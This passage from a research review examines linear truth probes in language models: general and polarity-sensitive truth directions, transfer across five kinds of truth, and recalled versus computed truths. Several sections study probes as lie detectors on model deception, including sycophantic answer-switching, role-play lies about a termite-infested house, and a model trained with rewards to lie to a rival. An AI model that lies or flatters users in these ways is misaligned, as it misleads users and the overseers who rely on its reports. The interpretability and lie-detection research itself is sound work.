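Vicidomini measured this in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at layer 14, which was chosen for its results on affirmative facts. The cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$, which is 1 for parallel directions and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.415. If $t_A$ and $t_N$ are about equally long, *P* is about 1.6 times as long as *G*. Vicidomini's scores show the reversal that the formula predicts when *P* is longer, with an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones.

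Vicidomini also looked for the strongest direction in the differences between paired true and false sentences, using pairs of both polarities without polarity labels. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$. Methods that find the largest source of variation may therefore find the polarity-sensitive direction first, at least in a small model at this depth.

The general direction is also harder for a model to produce. If the activations contained only two features, one for whether the claim without "not" is true and one for whether "not" is present, no weighted sum of them could correctly classify all four sentences about Paris. Whatever the weights, the two true sentences and the two false ones have the same total score, so the true sentences can't both score above both false ones. A direction that works for sentences with and without "not" therefore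 shows that the model has already combined the claim with the "not".

### How the general direction does on new sentence forms

Bürger and colleagues tested the idea on six topics: cities, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, classes of animals, inventors' home countries and assorted scientific facts. For each topic they used affirmative statements, negated statements, and statements joined with "and" and "or". They also translated 50 sentences from each affirmative and negated set into German. Most of their results come from layer 12 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

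To find how many directions the truth signal occupies, they subtracted the overall mean for each topic and sentence form, averaged the true and false statements separately, and ran principal component analysis on the averages. With affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the variance in these averages. After they added negated statements, two components together explained more than 60% and were nearly parallel to $t_G$ and $t_P$ (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding German statements and statements joined with "and" or "or" produced no sizeable third component. The two components explained about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, so the truth signal is a small part of what the model represents at that layer.

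A direction trained on affirmative city sentences worked on affirmative scientific facts but not on negated statements. Adding negated city sentences to the training set made the direction work on negated statements and better separate true from false compounds with "and" and "or". Adding the compounds themselves improved results only marginally.

Their full classifier, TTPD, scores a statement along $t_G$ and along the direction for polarity, so that the cut-off can differ between affirmative and negated sentences. They compared it with logistic regression, the mass-mean probe and contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no truth labels and looks for a direction along which statements with opposite truth values lie far apart. When they held out one topic at a time, the average accuracies were:

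| Method | Accuracy on unseen topics |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.6% |
| TTPD | 93.9% |
| Mass-mean probe | 92.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% |

Separating $t_G$ from $t_P$ did not help here, because the training data already contained both polarities and the test sentences had the same form. It did help with new forms, where TTPD was more accurate than logistic regression and contrast-consistent search on statements joined with "and" or "or". Its accuracy on German was only a few percentage points lower than on English.

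Number comparisons were also absent from the training data, but TTPD classified 98% of "larger than" and 99% of "smaller than" sentences correctly. Logistic regression averaged 90% and 92%, with standard deviations of 15 and 11 points across random samples of the training data. True and false sentences of both kinds separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, so this model does not seem to treat "smaller than" as the negation of "larger than". Bürger and colleagues prefer $t_G$ and $t_P$ to separate directions for affirmative and negated statements because some statements, such as these comparisons, belong to neither group.

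The last test used role-play. In one scenario the model plays an estate agent who has to sell a house with termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. The first author sorted the replies by hand into 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. TTPD classified 94% of these correctly and logistic regression 79%. Truth here depends on the scenario rather than on world knowledge, so the test goes further than a change of grammar. However, the model usually lied when it had an incentive to and seldom lied otherwise. Only six honest replies came from scenarios with an incentive to lie, which is too few to show whether the classifier detects the lie or the incentive.

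Bürger and colleagues also found signs of structure beyond the two directions, $t_G$ and $t_P$. They removed both from the training activations and trained a new direction on what was left. The new direction still separated true from false city statements but failed on other topics, which suggests that some features correlate with truth only within one topic. When they added "and" sentences to the training set, the direction worked again on "and" and "or" sentences about other topics. Compound statements may therefore have their own truth signal, though a minor one, since it did not appear as a third component.

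### Why "and" and "or" are an easier test than "not"

A probe can do well on compounds without the model having applied "and" or "or" at all. In Marks and Tegmark's "and" sentences, each part is true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that half of the compounds are true. Suppose a probe detects only whether the second part is true. Every true compound has a true second part, but so do about 41% of the false ones. The probe's AUROC is then

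$$0.59 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.41 \approx 0.79$$

The calculation for their "or" sentences gives the same figure. A classifier can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.79 using only one part of the sentence and ignoring the connective.

A probe that counts how many of the two parts are true does better still. An "and" sentence is true only when both parts are true, and an "or" sentence is true when at least one is, so within each type the count ranks every true compound above every false one. The AUROC is therefore 1 for each type, although the score ignores the connective. This shortcut does not work for negation, as the four sentences about Paris showed.

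Counting true parts fails if "and" and "or" must share one cut-off. With a cut-off that is right for "and", the probe accepts an "or" sentence only if both parts are true, so its accuracy on Marks and Tegmark's "or" sentences would be about 59%. Accuracy at a shared cut-off is therefore more informative than AUROC for these sentences. A more direct test would take compounds with exactly one true part and compare the "or" versions, which are true, with the "and" versions, which are false, because the two sets would differ only in the connective.

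The "or" sentences of Bürger and colleagues are even easier for most topics. A typical one places the city of Malacca in either Malaysia or Vietnam. At most one of the two countries is right, so the sentence is true whenever it names the correct country. A feature for close association between city and country would be enough to tell the true sentences from the false ones.

### How the two directions change from layer to layer

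Poulis and colleagues dispute the general significance of the two-dimensional picture. They repeated the measurements on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, training a probe on plain city sentences at each of its 32 layers. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on held-out plain sentences. On negated sentences, their AUROC was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and they transferred well only in the middle layers.

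They then measured the share of truth-related variance along each direction. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for $t_P$ and 0.1 for $t_G$. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, both shares were about 0.33. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more and the share of $t_P$ was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

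The variance shares fit the condition for reversal. If a direction's share of the variance is roughly proportional to its squared length, the cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ should be about −0.58 at layer 7 and about 0 at layer 12. A probe trained on affirmative statements should then reverse on negated statements at layer 7 and perform at chance on them at layer 12. It did reverse at layer 7, and Bürger and colleagues found that their affirmative direction did not accurately separate true from false negated statements at layer 12. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in plots of Llama 2 13B, in which city sentences and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles later, and finally in the same direction.

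A natural explanation is that the model first retrieves which country goes with which city and applies the "not" afterwards. The strongest signal in early layers would then be whether the city and country match, and in later layers it would be whether the whole sentence is true.

Poulis and colleagues' correction is limited. They show that the balance between $t_G$ and $t_P$ depends on the layer, but $t_G$ becomes the larger, so their result supports a general direction across polarity. They also infer from the small share of variance along $t_G$ in early layers that the model has not yet computed the truth direction. This does not follow, because a direction can carry little of the variance and still separate statements well. In Vicidomini's Qwen model, $t_P$ was larger than $t_G$ at layer 14, yet $t_G$ already separated true from false negated facts with an AUROC of 0.954. The share of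 variance predicts which direction a probe trained on affirmative sentences will pick up. Testing whether a general direction exists at a layer requires training on both polarities there.

### Which models transfer from plain facts to negated ones

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, the researchers suspected that an inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed to the probe was actually inside the model. For each of the six topics, they trained four kinds of probe, including a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

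| Model | Topics with successful transfer (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion (base and chat) | 0 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion (base and chat) | 4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion (base and instruct) | 4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion (base) | 5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion (instruct) | 6 |

From the chat version of the 13-billion-parameter model upward, the choice of probe made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that simple probes are enough to find it. They also checked that the probes weren't creating the signal. On activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with random weights, the probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 for statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

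The trend with capability is clear, but the threshold is lenient, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would count as a success. The choice of layer also matters. The researchers used activations from only one layer of each model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 this was layer 12, the same layer number at which Poulis and colleagues found $t_G$ and $t_P$ evenly matched. The result of four topics out of six may therefore understate what the model represents a few layers later.

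Poulis and colleagues also found consistently strong transfer among plain, negated and "and" sentences about cities in the later layers of four other small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Small models can therefore have a truth direction that still works for negated sentences, at least on one easy topic. The failure of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all six topics may reflect how well it was trained as much as its size.

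*Probing the Geometry of Truth* also trained probes on all the plain and negated statements and tested them on statements joined with "and" or "or". In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic. The probes did better on "and" than on "or" for animals, chemical symbols and translations, and the paper suggests that "or" may be harder for the model to interpret. But a probe that detects only whether the last part is true would also score above 0.5, at about 0.75 to 0.79. The result shows that truth directions from simple facts carry over to sentences containing those facts, but it is weak evidence that the model computes whether the whole sentence is true.

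Negation is a harder test than "and" or "or", and the evidence does not establish that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction. A probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones whenever the polarity-sensitive signal is at least as large as the general one, even if the general one exists. Bürger and colleagues found the general signal by training on both polarities in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and in 7-billion-parameter models from the Mistral and Gemma families. In the Gemma model, $t_G$ alone was noticeably less accurate than $t_G$ and $t_P$ together would have been. The general signal seems to be relatively stronger in more capable models, so in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 a probe trained only on plain facts points close to the general direction. Finding that direction in a smaller model, or in an early layer of a larger one, requires training data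 that includes negated sentences.

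## Testing one probe on five kinds of truth

The comparisons so far changed the grammar or the topic of factual statements. "The city of Paris is not in Italy", for example, is still true because of where Paris is. Testing whether one direction also covers laws of logic, definitions, stories and moral judgments requires varying what makes the claims true. In the most direct test of this kind, Ying and colleagues collected five sets of true and false claims, trained a linear probe on each set, and scored every probe on the other four sets.

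### The FLEED dataset

FLEED stands for fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional. Ying and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for an initial list of 300 to 600 true claims of each kind except ethical. For the empirical list, they asked for basic, widely known facts from varied subjects that were simple, uncontroversial and easy to verify.

Ying and colleagues then asked Gemini to make the claims false by adding "not" or "no", replacing a key term with its opposite, changing a quantity, or substituting wrong information. They removed weak or ambiguous claims by hand, which left about 1,200 claims of each kind, half of them true.

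| Kind | True claim | False version | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes | Changed quantity |
| Definitional | Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O | Water is a chemical compound with the formula CO₂ | Substituted information |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c | Direct negation |
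| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark | Substituted information |

For the ethical set, Ying and colleagues kept 4,000 ETHICS items shorter than 100 characters. The true and false versions of each item differ only in the verdict, "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

### Fitting the probe

The main experiments use Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, trained to follow instructions. Each claim appears as the assistant's reply to the user message "Please tell me a fact" or, in the ethical set, to a description of the action.

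Ying and colleagues compared three ways of finding the direction: the difference of means, logistic regression, and linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference of means for the covariance of the activations. They also tried every fifth layer, and tested averaging the activations over the reply's tokens, using only the last token, and using each token separately. Logistic regression on averaged activations at layer 33, with a very small penalty on large weights, transferred best among the FLEED kinds.

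They therefore chose the probe for how well it transferred between the same kinds of truth on which they report transfer. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the model has a shared direction. But the scores are too high to predict how well a probe at another layer would transfer, since Poulis and colleagues found that transfer varies across layers even where probes are nearly perfect on their own task.

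### Strong transfer among the five kinds

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new claims of the kind it was trained on. Probes trained on one kind also transferred well to the other four, and the definitional probe reached 0.99 on empirical claims. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. If each kind of truth had its own unrelated direction, probes would have scores near 0.5 on the other kinds, so we can reject that hypothesis for these claims and models.

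The 0.99 is the least informative of these results, because definitions and empirical facts are hard to separate. FLEED's definitional set includes the statement that water has the formula H₂O. When Ying and colleagues showed Gemini how to make empirical claims false, one of their examples was that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen. A probe that transfers between these sets is still classifying nearly the same kind of statement.

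A probe trained on empirical claims also ranks claims that are true only in a story, such as "Peter Pan can fly", above false ones, so it detects something broader than agreement with the real world. It may detect whether a claim is correct in the context the sentence implies, or something simpler, such as how often terms like "Captain America" and "Steve Rogers" occur together.

The ethical claims are the hardest case because the reply is always one of two sentences that differ only by "not". Suppose the activations held only two features, one for whether the action is wrong and one for whether the reply contains "not". If wrong and acceptable actions each appear with both verdicts, no weighted sum of these features can pick out the true verdicts, for the same reason as with the four sentences about Paris. The model must already have combined the action with the verdict, and the result must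 lie partly along the direction that separates true from false facts.

The ethical set also has its own prompt format. If the probes had failed on it, we couldn't have told whether the format or the kind of truth was responsible. The format matters less given that they succeeded, because a change of format can easily break a probe, but it is hard to see how it could make an unrelated probe work.

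### Sycophantic answers

The probes did much worse on a form of lying called sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they already believe. Ying and colleagues built a dataset of it from multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine, taken from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. They recorded the model's answer to each question, then asked again with an invented user who described an impressive career and said which answer they believed was right. One of the four users was a physics professor at Stanford.

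Suppose the model first answers (A) to a question about an integral. If the user favours (D) and the model switches to (D), the reply counts as a lie. The matching honest example has the same biography and question, but the user favours (A) and the model answers (A). The model wrote all these replies itself, unlike the FLEED claims. The 70-billion-parameter Llama switched to the user's answer on 8.5% of the questions, and more often when its first answer was unsure or wrong.

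Probes trained on the truth types had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these replies, close to guessing. Probes trained on sycophancy also failed on the truth types, scoring 0.60 on definitional claims. A difference in what the labels mean doesn't explain the failure. A reply counts as a lie if it departs from the model's first answer, so a "lie" may be correct if the first answer was wrong. But the results were much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had first answered correctly.

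The format and difficulty of the questions might explain the result. In FLEED the reply is a whole claim about something well known, while in the sycophancy questions it is a letter whose truth depends on solving the problem. To isolate the effect of sycophancy, an experimenter would have to test the FLEED probes on right and wrong answers to the same questions with no user opinion. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly on chats, so format may matter here.

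Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, disputes that truth and sycophancy are represented so differently. Pandey used trivia questions in which the user states a right or a wrong answer, and trained logistic-regression probes to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The probes used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model replied. Pandey then tested whether they could separate true from false statements about other facts.

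| Model | AUROC on true and false statements |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.85 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.61 |

Pandey suggests that Ying and colleagues' probes failed because they picked up features specific to each dataset along with the shared one, whereas a difference of means keeps only the shared feature. But the probes behind the scores in the table were also logistic regressions, so the type of probe can't be the whole reason. The two experiments also test different things. Pandey's probe has to detect that the user has said something false (input truth), while Ying and colleagues' probe has to detect from the model's own reply that the model has abandoned its first answer. A model could represent the user's error clearly while reading the question and much less clearly while writing "I believe the best answer is (D)".

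### When the user asks for falsehoods

The second failure involved statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, placed after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Ying and colleagues call the resulting dataset expectation-inverted. They label true statements as lies and false ones as honest, because the user now expects falsehoods.

With these labels, a probe that followed literal truth would rank the true statements higher and get an AUROC near 0, while one that followed what the user had asked for would score near 1. The FLEED probes scored about 0.55, which matches neither. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on FLEED.

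Swapping the two labels turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so we can convert both scores to measure literal truth. The FLEED probes then score about 0.45 on statements made under the dishonest prompt, so they no longer distinguish true from false. The probe trained under the dishonest prompt scores about 0.72 on FLEED, so it still distinguishes them moderately well when the prompt is ordinary. This second result looks like a complete failure in the original table partly because of the labels.

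Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains why a probe trained only on ordinary prompts is ambiguous in this way. The user in the FLEED prompt asks for a fact, so a true claim is also the reply the user wants, and we can't tell from the training labels whether the probe has learned "this is true" or "this is what the user asked for". Jayabahu calls this complete overlap of two labels perfect aliasing.

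Jayabahu built a game to separate the true value from the model's answer. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. A probe for the true value, fitted to conversations with the ally, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, meaning it ranked the values almost exactly backwards. A probe fitted to both had an AUROC of 1.000, so the activations still carried the true value. However, the prompt states the value, so the second probe may be detecting a stored copy of it, which wouldn't exist for a fact the model has to recall.

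The same ambiguity can resolve differently from case to case. Two of Jayabahu's models learned to give the rival a fixed answer, and probes fitted to these models' conversations with the ally did not reverse on the rival, scoring 0.82 and 0.97. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, two probes were both perfect on conversations with the ally, yet one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same conversations with the rival. An intermediate score like Ying and colleagues' 0.55 is therefore not surprising. Probes can also read the answer the prompt prescribes. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that linear probes could predict whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 or a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would output "True" or "False", whether or not the instructions called for deception.

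### One probe trained on everything

Ying and colleagues next trained a single probe on all the datasets together: FLEED, both kinds of lying, and three older tests in which a model lies to reach a goal (insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play). The joint probe did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on one dataset. In a related experiment, the accuracy of the first direction fitted to all the datasets ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading.

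The FLEED probes fail on sycophancy and the sycophancy probe fails on FLEED, but one direction works on both. So a real model can behave like the earlier two-dimensional example, where a probe failed to transfer even though one direction worked for both kinds of truth. Orgad's and Azizian's groups inferred separate representations from failed transfer, and this result weakens that inference.

The size of the data helps to explain why probes so often miss a shared direction. An activation in this model has 8,192 numbers, and a probe for one of the Gemini-written kinds trains on about 960 claims. With more dimensions than examples, there are nearly always many directions that separate the training claims perfectly. The fitting procedure picks one according to its penalty on large weights, and nothing in a set of definitions discourages it from picking a direction that fails on sycophancy. (Ying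 and colleagues also developed a measure of how similar two probes are, which predicts transfer much better than the ordinary cosine does.)

The joint probe's success does not establish that the model has one representation of truth. The expectation-inverted data make this unusually clear, because a probe that succeeds there can't be tracking literal truth. Let *u* be the average shift from false to true claims under the ordinary prompt, and *v* the same shift under the dishonest prompt. Since the labels are swapped in the second case, a direction *w* that fits both must satisfy

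$$w\cdot u>0,\qquad w\cdot v<0$$

If the prompt made no difference, *v* would point the same way as *u* and no *w* could satisfy both conditions. The joint probe does satisfy them, so the model must represent the truth of a statement differently in the two datasets. The probe may detect a real signal for "this is what the user expects", or it may add up two unrelated signals, as a probe can do with unrelated shifts for factual and logical truth.

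Testing the joint probe on a dataset left out of its training would help decide between these. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Confidence Manifold*, using question-answering datasets and the correct and incorrect answers they supplied. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, which covered science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. When the researchers trained on several datasets and tested on one they had held back, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

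This is better evidence for a shared direction than the joint probe's success, but it has limits. Cho and colleagues left the HaluEval dataset out of the average, and the TruthfulQA probe ranked answers in reverse on that dataset. Three GPT-2 models, all under a billion parameters, gained almost nothing from the extra training data. They were also the only models in the comparison without instruction tuning, so either their size or their training could be the reason.

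### Before and after chat training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives a base model, and then train it to follow instructions and hold conversations, which gives a chat model. Ying and colleagues compared the two stages to find out when sycophancy separates from other kinds of falsehood. In the base versions of Llama with 70 and 8 billion parameters, probes trained on the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama showed the same trend.

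They conclude that chat training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of untruth, and suggest this may be why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The result depends somewhat on how the probe is fitted. In two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap between base and chat versions appeared only after the researchers raised the probe's penalty on large weights from 10⁻⁴ to 1. Even in the base models, 0.74 is far below the scores among the five truth types, so chat training can explain only part of the distance.

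The link to behaviour is also uncertain. Pandey compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.3, which has the same base weights but newer chat training. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%. Yet the attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that mattered most for sycophancy still largely matched those that mattered most for false statements, with 57 of the top 72 shared in the older model and 51 in the newer. Pandey also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against sycophancy. The rate fell from 28% to 2%, but transfer between sycophancy and false statements barely changed.

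A developer can therefore change how sycophantic a model is without much changing how its truth and sycophancy signals relate. Pandey compared models that already had chat training, so the first round of that training could still have caused the separation Ying and colleagues found.

### What the five categories leave out

Gemini wrote four of the five sets, so they may share habits of style unrelated to truth, a risk that Ying and colleagues acknowledge. For example, every false claim is an altered version of a true one, sometimes made by adding "not", but the procedure does not deliberately produce true claims containing "not". The word therefore tends to signal falsehood, and the sets lack the balance between affirmative and negated statements that Bürger and colleagues found so important.

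We can estimate how much a probe could gain from this. If a quarter of the false claims contained "not" and none of the true ones did, a detector for that word would have an AUROC of

$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.5\approx 0.63$$

Even if half of the false claims contained the word, the figure would be only 0.75. The word alone can't explain scores near 0.99, but other traces of the editing might add to its effect.

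A wording-only baseline would measure the total effect. *How High Is 0.6?* computes one for Marks and Tegmark's data by training a classifier on the words of the statements, without a language model. This classifier had an accuracy of 0.49 when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, compared with 0.97 for the probes. Ying and colleagues report no such baseline for FLEED. They instead plot the activations along the directions of greatest variation, and observe that true and false claims mix together there. The plot rules out a large difference between the two groups but not a subtle difference in wording, because a probe can use directions along which the activations vary very little.

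The "commonsense" items in FLEED are all moral judgments, and none of the five kinds of truth covers everyday physical knowledge. The strong transfer to ethical claims is therefore evidence about moral judgments that most people share, not about physical common sense.

The logic claims may not test inference. Typical examples are that equality is transitive, that the contrapositive of "If P then Q" is "If not Q, then not P", and that 99 is less than 100. Logic textbooks state the first two as general rules, so a model could recall them as it recalls the capital of France. The false versions often garble a familiar formula, as in the claim that the contrapositive is "If Q then P", and a model can recognise such a mistake without inference.

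A probe that transfers from facts to these claims shows that the model represents well-known truths about logic much as it does well-known truths about geography, but not that the same direction marks whether an unfamiliar argument is valid. Testing that would require claims with premises that were not in the training data, such as invented rules about invented objects, so that the model had to work out each conclusion.

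## Truths the model recalls and truths it must compute

A model can judge most of the claims discussed so far from memory, including the textbook rules that make up much of FLEED's logic set. Poulis and colleagues tested a truth probe on claims that require more than recall. They took a subject that even small models know well, which country a city is in, and increased the number of steps needed to get from that knowledge to deciding whether a claim is true. They did the same with arithmetic.

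### Nine tasks of increasing difficulty

| Group | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | One fact | The city of Boston is in the United States |
| Retrieval | One negated fact | The city of Boston is not in Australia |
| Retrieval | Two facts joined with "and" | It is the case both that … Paris is in France and … Dortmund is in Germany |
| Counting | Two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille |
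| Counting | Five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| Counting | Six cities, two countries | Exactly 2 … are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston |
| Arithmetic | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Arithmetic | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Arithmetic | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

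Each retrieval task has 1,594 statements, each counting task 2,000 and each arithmetic task 1,000, and half of the statements in every task are true. The calculations use whole numbers from 1 to 99 and the four basic operations. A false answer differs from the right one by at most 10, so its size rarely shows that it is wrong.

This design still leaves a shortcut. In an addition or a multiplication, only an error of exactly 10 leaves the last digit unchanged, so checking the last digit would catch about 90% of the false answers. A probe that detected only whether the last digit was right would have an AUROC of about 0.95. A high score on one-operation arithmetic therefore doesn't show that the model has computed the full result, since the score could come from the crude rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic neurons.

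Poulis and colleagues used instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. Most of the results below come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. At each of its 32 layers, they took the activation at the final token, subtracted the training set's average activation, and fitted a separate logistic-regression probe with no constant term for each task. They then tested each probe on all nine tasks.

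### Facts become readable before calculations

The probes for the three retrieval tasks were almost perfect by the early to middle layers. So was the probe for counting two cities, probably because the model can check each city against the country instead of counting. Truth became readable only in much later layers for the arithmetic and longer counting tasks.

The tasks also differed in how their directions changed from layer to layer. For the retrieval tasks, the direction changed sharply in the middle layers and then stayed much the same. One- and two-operation arithmetic showed a similar change at the layer where the probe's score jumped. For three-operation arithmetic and the longer counts, the direction never stopped drifting.

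Studies of how models do arithmetic help explain the delay. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 problems such as "42 + 20 − 15". Through roughly the first half of the layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over other problems containing the same token, which removed information about the other numbers in the problem. They then let the numbers reach the last token in only two middle layers, and the remaining computation took place at that token alone. On problems with three numbers, the reduced model still correctly answered 99.5% of the problems that the full model got right.

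So the model does not need to combine the numbers before the middle layers, which agrees with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that a probe could read the answer to a sum only from layer 16 onward. A claim about a well-known city does not require this step, so its truth can appear earlier. A study that reads every kind of truth at one early layer may therefore find a difference between facts and arithmetic that would disappear at a later layer.

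### Transfer breaks down at counting

Even at later layers, probes transferred poorly to the harder tasks. At layer 25, they still transferred well among the three retrieval tasks. But a probe trained on counting two cities scored 0.57 on counting five, while a probe trained on counting five scored 0.82. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic scored no more than about 0.65 on three operations.

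Poulis and colleagues shortened the list of five cities to find where the probes began to do worse. When probes were trained and tested on lists of the same length, performance dropped once the list had three cities, and was only slightly worse with four or five. With three cities the model has to work out how many match, which seems to be enough to make the signal less clear.

Sentence length can't explain the break. The "and" example in the table has 21 words when written in full and the five-city example has 14, yet the probes handle "and" almost perfectly. In the arithmetic tasks, however, extra operations always add symbols, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

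The strength of the signal also does not fully explain how well true and false statements separate. At layer 25, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance in the activations for plain facts, 1.0% for one-operation arithmetic and 1.1% for counting five cities. But true and false statements separated clearly in the one-operation task and hardly at all in the five-city task.

It helps to distinguish the five-city probe's score on its own task from the much lower score of the transferred probe. The probe's own score of 0.82 is what we would expect if the model worked out some of the statements and had no idea about the rest. Suppose the model settles a share *q* of the true statements and the same share of the false ones, and that a probe reads its verdicts perfectly. The probe then ranks every pair correctly except those in which the model has settled neither statement, where it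 guesses:

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2$$

A score of 0.82 corresponds to *q* = 0.4. The model would need to have settled only 40% of the statements.

If the model represented truth along one direction in both tasks and the two-city probe had found it, that probe would score about 0.82 on five cities, instead of the 0.57 it scored. The probe must have learned something else, at least in part. It may detect whether every city on the list matches the country, which predicts truth well for lists of two cities but poorly when the statement says that two out of five match. As with negation, the failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction. Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on a single task, so they could not find out whether training on short and long lists together would have uncovered one.

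Small training sets add to the difficulty, as they did for Ying and colleagues' probes. The five-city probe had 1,400 training examples and the arithmetic probes had 700, but each activation has 4,096 numbers, so even the score of 0.82 may understate what the activations contain.

### The effect of asking "Is the following correct?"

Poulis and colleagues repeated their experiments with the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the word "Answer:" after it. Probes trained on arithmetic, which had transferred poorly to facts when the statements were bare, now transferred almost perfectly. A probe trained on one-operation arithmetic scored 0.96 on the retrieval tasks at layer 25.

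For the same task, the direction found with the question had a low cosine similarity to the one found without it, but differently worded questions, including one that asked for "TRUE or FALSE", gave directions close to one another. With the question, the signal for one- and two-operation arithmetic built up gradually and peaked only in the final layers, and the probes for three-operation arithmetic did worse than on bare statements. Transfer to the longer counting tasks stayed poor with every wording.

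Control prompts showed that transfer improved only when the wording included both a request for a verdict and a cue to deliver it. When the researchers kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the directions were again close to those for bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright.", transfer did not improve. Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made little difference.

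This pattern suggests that the probe detects the answer the model is about to give. After "Answer:", the model has to produce something like "yes" or "no" whether the statement was about Paris or about 37 + 15. If so, arithmetic and facts share a direction for the answer, which need not be a direction for truth. Lu's distinction between a correct answer and one the model judges correct applies here, because such a probe would track the model's answer whether or not it was right. Testing this idea would require statements that the model judges wrongly, and Poulis and colleagues did not sort their statements by whether the model judged them correctly.

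The effect also varies between model families. In the Gemma models, the question improved transfer from counting to retrieval more than transfer from arithmetic to retrieval.

### Whether small models work out the answer

Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for statements that a model can check by recalling facts. The model may represent computed truth differently, along another direction or in a form that no linear probe can read. Or it may not have worked out the answer by the final token, in which case there is no truth value to find. Some of their prompts asked for a verdict, but they probed the models' activations and did not report the models' answers, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Other researchers have tested some of the same models on similar problems.

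For counting, the evidence favours the view that the model often hasn't found the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 41% of object-counting questions right when it had to answer at once and 80% when it wrote out its reasoning first. On multistep arithmetic problems with longer expressions than those in the nine tasks, the figures were 0.4% and 66%.

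The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 struggles with much simpler arithmetic than this. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 8,547 expressions with two operations and only single-digit numbers, such as "2 + 3 × 3". It answered 4,401 correctly, or 51%. Poulis and colleagues used numbers up to 99, so their two-operation task probably contains many statements that this model can't judge. In 64% of the cases where the model answered correctly, the intermediate result was the leading candidate for the next token at some point between layers 16 and 27 of 28. A truth value that depends on this result would form in a later layer.

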